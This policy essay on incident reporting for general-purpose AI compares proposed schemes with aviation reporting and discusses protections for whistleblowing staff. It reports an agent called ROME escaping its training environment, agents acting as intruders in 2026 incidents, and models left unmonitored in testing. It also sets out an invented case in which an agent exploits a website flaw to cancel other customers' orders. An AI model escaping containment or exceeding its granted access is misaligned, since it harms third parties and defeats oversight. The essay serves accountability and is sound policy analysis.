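In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026), of the think tank RAND, studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides. They call NASA's aviation system the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it would suit AI. US railways resemble airlines much more than AI companies do, since they have unions, a safety regulator and accidents that outsiders can see. Yet only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined the confidential close-call programme that NASA runs for them, and some left because they thought it ineffective.

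Wei and Heim give several reasons to doubt that aviation's approach would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which investigators would need. Airlines run some of their reporting programmes jointly with unions, but AI companies have almost no unions. The FAA works closely with the airlines it regulates, and the same closeness in AI could let companies steer their regulator. Aviation incidents also stay within aviation, whereas a general-purpose model can cause harm in a bank, a school or a hospital, where the people who notice do not work for the developer.

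Removing a company's name from a report would also hide very little, because there are so few leading AI developers. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists only six member companies. NASA can protect pilots this way because there are so many of them. But an authority with so few companies to watch could investigate every serious report in depth, which NASA's analysts cannot do with more than two million reports.

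The most important difference between aviation and AI is how visible mistakes are. Justin Philip Flores pointed out in a comment on CircleID that radar can show a pilot's mistake without a report. He contrasted this with ROME, an AI agent that escaped its training environment at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall detected the escape, but the training team first took it for an ordinary security incident and traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. By Flores's account, the team reported it as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press did not pick it up for months.

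Radar can reveal aviation incidents that nobody reports. Incidents that stay inside an AI laboratory have to be detected in other ways, which could include preserved logs, outside assessors with access to them, and the company's own staff.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit evaluator that examined the Hugging Face breach.

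*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI's search for the source of a leak. On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had passed on what its staff had told him. Its security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

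OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, but did not say what information they mishandled. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

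According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says she was told she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

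Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A developer has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, which Anthropic also excludes from what its staff may tell METR. But OpenAI has published no evidence, and its explanation of Wang's case is hard to follow, because the spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the email access itself.

The dismissals could discourage reporting whichever account is true. As Understanding AI points out, OpenAI would have had strong reasons to deny retaliating against critics if it had done so, so the remaining staff can learn little from its denial. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October, the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are in a dispute with the company, so their letter is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. But staff who see colleagues dismissed without written reasons cannot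 know which conversations are safe.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. Their letter, which cites The New York Times, states that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If that is correct, staff knew of the danger long before any reporting deadline could have started.

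### What would protect staff

Pilots are protected when they report their own mistakes. An AI engineer who accidentally switches off a safeguard needs the same protection, and a just culture policy could provide it. Employees who report their employer's decisions are harder to protect. Removing names from published reports does little for AI staff, who have more to fear from their employer than from the public, because managers know who was on duty and who raised the issue.

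California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act on the problem. It does not list outside assessors such as METR, even those the company invited in. Legislators could close the gap by adding any assessor that a developer has engaged. Korbak has asked for a simpler measure, clear company rules on how staff may talk to auditors.

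The terms of OpenAI's newer assessments show how much control a company can keep. On 16 November it announced agreements with four outside groups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo must also keep a record of formal conversations and may discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). NASA's analysts, by contrast, can telephone a pilot in private and use the answer without anyone's permission.

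In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating one part of a model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented Apollo's initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is unclear how much the limits matter in practice.

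Published reports should still describe junior staff by role, as aviation reports do. This protects identities better in AI incidents than in crashes, since the public has no flight number to start searching from. The case for protecting executives is weaker. A report could name the post of whoever decided to continue a test, without discussing the person, so that readers would know which level of the company made the decision.

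### Private conversations as evidence

Investigators of an AI incident may need to read conversations in which a user told a chatbot about an illness or a divorce. Pilots know that a recorder is running in the cockpit, but these users do not expect an investigator to read what they wrote, and they usually did nothing to cause the incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what investigators would need after an attack on an AI agent, including every message between agent and user, the model's reasoning, and the data the agent read or changed. An agent may take dozens of steps before anything goes wrong, and the text that misled it may exist only while the agent is running.

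Keeping all this data conflicts with the data-protection principle of collecting no more personal information than necessary. Removing names is not enough to protect privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from data that companies had pseudonymised. EU law requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly.

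One proposal would separate what a developer must keep from what it must disclose. A court might see the full record, while researchers trying to reproduce the failure might see part of it and the public only broad categories. The proposal would also avoid free-text descriptions in standard reports because they are hard to make private. That goes too far for public reports. Tesla's withheld crash narratives show how much readers lose without a description of what happened, and a company could use its customers' privacy as a reason to hide its own failure. It would be better to describe in full what the model did and leave out what the user wrote, unless the user agrees to publication.

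The user, or the family if the user has died, should decide whether a conversation is made public. When relatives blame a chatbot for a suicide, as in the lawsuit that Character.AI settled, the conversation is the central evidence, and the family may want people to read it.

Publishing only totals does not fully protect confidentiality, because competitors can also file reports. If an office announces that it received four reports of stolen model weights, a company that filed three of them can infer that a rival filed the fourth.

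Users also report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Yet Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for users to report harm.

### Naming companies and forgiving them

The case for naming AI companies in public reports is at least as strong as the case for naming airlines. There are so few developers that hiding one company's name casts suspicion on the others. Publicity can also prompt rivals to check their own systems. Flores noted that Anthropic began searching its logs only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

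Incident reports would be more useful if companies also published how much people use their models. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares press-based records of self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires. The AI Incident Database held 75 such incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and entries appeared an average of 170 days after the event. California also collects the distance each company drives, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile. Developers of AI agents don't have to publish equivalent data, such as the number of tasks completed, so a rise in incidents could simply reflect greater use.

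Companies fear that reports will become evidence in lawsuits. McGregor points to a March 2026 jury verdict that held Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incident findings into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might fix products, but injured users would have less chance of learning why they were hurt. Wei and Heim warn that companies may also deliberately keep fewer records, so a reporting duty needs to come with a duty to preserve evidence.

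A safe harbour, which would shield a company from some liability if it reports promptly, might make companies less afraid to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends one as part of any new regulatory system. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of lawsuits. But the survey measured intentions, and doctors have more personal reasons for fear than companies do.

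Evidence suggests that companies respond to reporting duties even without immunity. Wei and Heim describe research on US laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general, who can prosecute the companies. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. After states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

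Flores has doubts about immunity because the public knew nothing of the incidents disclosed over the summer until the companies chose to speak. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the number is right, outsiders had probably heard of only a few of them, and a broad immunity might have prevented the lawsuit that made the rest public.

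The objection is strongest against protection that depends only on reporting soon after discovery. Anthropic took far longer to find the false homicide tip than to report it. A company that rarely checks its logs could still claim to have reported promptly. A safe harbour therefore seems justified only if it requires the company to look for incidents on a schedule and covers only fines, so that people who suffered harm can still sue.

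For voluntary schemes, IAPS suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually while they take part in good faith. If a company would forfeit $100 million for hiding an incident and had a 5% chance of being caught, hiding it would cost $5 million on average, 100 times as much as under California's maximum fine. That is a much better incentive to report, but like a fine, it still depends on someone finding out.

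### Where the main proposals disagree

Wei and Heim recommend separate systems for learning and for accountability, since a company will not report freely to an agency that may fine it. Regulators would receive mandatory reports of serious harm, while an agency without enforcement powers could collect voluntary reports. Separate channels can also reach people a single system misses. In the longer version of their study, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes run by the FAA, for groups such as dispatchers, flight attendants and mechanics. But separate channels risk fragmenting reporting. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

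Dixon and Frase instead propose one national framework that agencies could adapt. Their proposal, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, as the NTSB does for transport.

GovAI's September brief recommends amending the existing laws rather than replacing them. The changes would cover near misses and incidents during internal testing, and would require independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to identify whose agent caused an incident, and a list of the data that developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan fixes, and authorities would check that they had made them. The brief also recommends trying out safe harbours, which is a sensible way to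 begin because nobody yet knows whether they would lead AI companies to report more.

The Frontier Model Forum takes the opposite view on near misses. It would limit mandatory reports to clearly defined serious events and leave early warnings to voluntary sharing, which its members have practised under an agreement signed in March 2025. It also wants deadlines long enough for proper analysis and no duty to report triggered by voluntary sharing. These proposals would benefit companies, but the Forum is right that an authority that receives too many minor reports may overlook the serious ones. That seems less likely with six large developers than in medicine.

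In CircleID, Gabriel Accascina argues that a neutral public institution should play the role that NASA plays for pilots. He notes that the Linux Foundation's draft SAFE scheme admits governments only as "non-controlling observers". He proposes "reports confidential, lessons public" as the default, with narrow exceptions that expire, and would not let the company involved be the sole judge of what is safe to publish. He compares the draft with the private management of internet addresses, which began in 1998 and took until 2016 to gain full international legitimacy. But he would not give public institutions access to the confidential reports, which they would need to do NASA's job.

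*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies disclose severe incidents, much as the SEC requires for cyber incidents. It also recommends a voluntary, anonymised database at the standards agency NIST. Insurers need such data to set prices. The paper's authors include people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not all endorse every recommendation.

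| Proposal | Must companies report near misses? | Who receives the reports? | What protects companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Usually not; voluntary reports can cover them | Regulators for mandatory reports, other agencies for voluntary ones | Clear limits on liability, mainly for voluntary reports |
| Dixon and Frase | Yes, in their later work | An independent outside body | No specific proposal in the summary of their plan |
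| GovAI | Yes | Authorities under existing laws, with independent investigators | Trial safe harbours |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Government for serious events, other companies for early warnings | Voluntary sharing does not trigger a reporting duty |
| Accascina | No | An industry exchange with public institutions involved | Confidential reports |
| Trout and colleagues | No | The public for severe incidents, NIST for the rest | Anonymity in the NIST database |

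McGregor proposes that governments start with security incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system, because companies and officials already cooperate on software flaws. Starting there is politically easier, but it would have excluded most of the 2026 incidents, in which the AI agent was the intruder.

### One invented incident under a model rule

The rule below combines parts of these proposals with rules from other industries. It covers any event in which a model changes an outsider's system without permission, even if nobody gets hurt.

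Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI agent to follow up on a late order and gives it her password for the supplier's website. The agent finds a flaw in the site, cancels 40 other pharmacies' orders and sends her the stock. The supplier's staff notice the cancellations that afternoon and restore the orders, but they don't know that an AI cancelled them. Two days earlier, an engineer at the developer had switched off a check that makes the agent ask before changing other people's records, and had forgotten to switch it back on. On day 6 the developer finds the event in its weekly review of the agent's logs. California's law would not require a report, because nobody died or was hurt.

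| Day | Recipient | What they learn | Names removed | Kept secret for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The supplier | What the agent changed, which account it used and how the flaw works | Engineer | Nothing about the supplier's own system |
| 7 | The pharmacist | What the agent did, and that she should change her password | Engineer, other pharmacies | How the flaw works |
| 9 | A safety body with no power to impose fines | The developer, the model, the known facts and the open questions | Engineer, pharmacist | Nothing |
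| 9 | The regulator | That the developer has filed a report, with its date and category | Engineer, pharmacist, supplier | How the flaw works |
| 20 | Other developers | That an agent used one customer's login to alter other customers' orders | Developer, engineer, pharmacist, supplier | How the flaw works |
| 36 | The public | The developer, the model, what the agent did and how long detection took | Engineer, pharmacist, and the supplier unless it agrees | How the flaw works |
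| 96, or sooner if the supplier has fixed it | The public | How the flaw worked | Same as on day 36 | Anything that would let someone repeat the attack elsewhere |
| 371 | The public | The causes and recommendations, or a statement of progress | Engineer and pharmacist; executives identified by post | Same as on day 96 |

The deadlines run from discovery on day 6. They are 24 hours for the supplier and the pharmacist, 72 hours for the authorities, 14 days for other developers, and 30 days, 90 days and a year for the public. Each choice has a precedent or is new, and each has a serious objection:

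| Choice | Borrowed or new | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must check agents' logs every week | New | Agents produce too many records for people to read, so a superficial automated check might satisfy the rule |
| Affected people hear within 24 hours | Borrowed from data-breach laws, with a tighter deadline | An early warning may be wrong |
| The first report may be incomplete | Borrowed from Annex 13 | Companies may never supply the missing facts |
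| A body that cannot impose fines receives the report | Borrowed from NASA's scheme | It cannot order a company to stop a dangerous agent |
| The regulator learns only that a report exists | New | It must spend money finding facts that another agency already has |
| Other developers get an early alert | Borrowed from NASA's alerts | Rivals may work out whose agent it was |
| The public learns the developer's name | Borrowed from accident reports | Companies will classify fewer events as incidents |
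| The engineer and the user stay anonymous | Borrowed from Annex 13 and EU law | The engineer's managers already know who it was |
| A private victim may stay anonymous | New | Outsiders cannot check the developer's account with the victim |
| Technical details wait up to 90 days | Borrowed from software security practice | Other users of the same software remain exposed without knowing why |
| A developer that meets the deadlines pays no fine | Borrowed from the FAA's programme for airlines, with the weekly check as a new condition | The company escapes a penalty for a failure it could have prevented |
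| A developer must give the safety body written reasons before dismissing anyone who has spoken to it | New | Someone who really is leaking secrets may keep their job for longer |

The objection to naming the developer is the most serious, because the developer decides on day 6 whether the event counts. The definition leaves little room for argument here, since the agent plainly changed records that the pharmacist had no right to alter. Staff who know about the event could also tell the safety body themselves, and the written-reasons requirement would make it harder to punish them. That protection justifies the risk of shielding a leaker for a few days, during which the company could suspend their access to sensitive files.

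The developer's relief from the fine depends on the weekly check. Here the developer found the event within a week and met every deadline, so it pays nothing to the regulator, although the supplier can still sue for its losses. If the developer had first looked at the logs on day 72, it could have met all the later deadlines and still lost the protection. The public would have waited until day 102 to learn of the event, and the agent might have gone on changing other customers' orders throughout.
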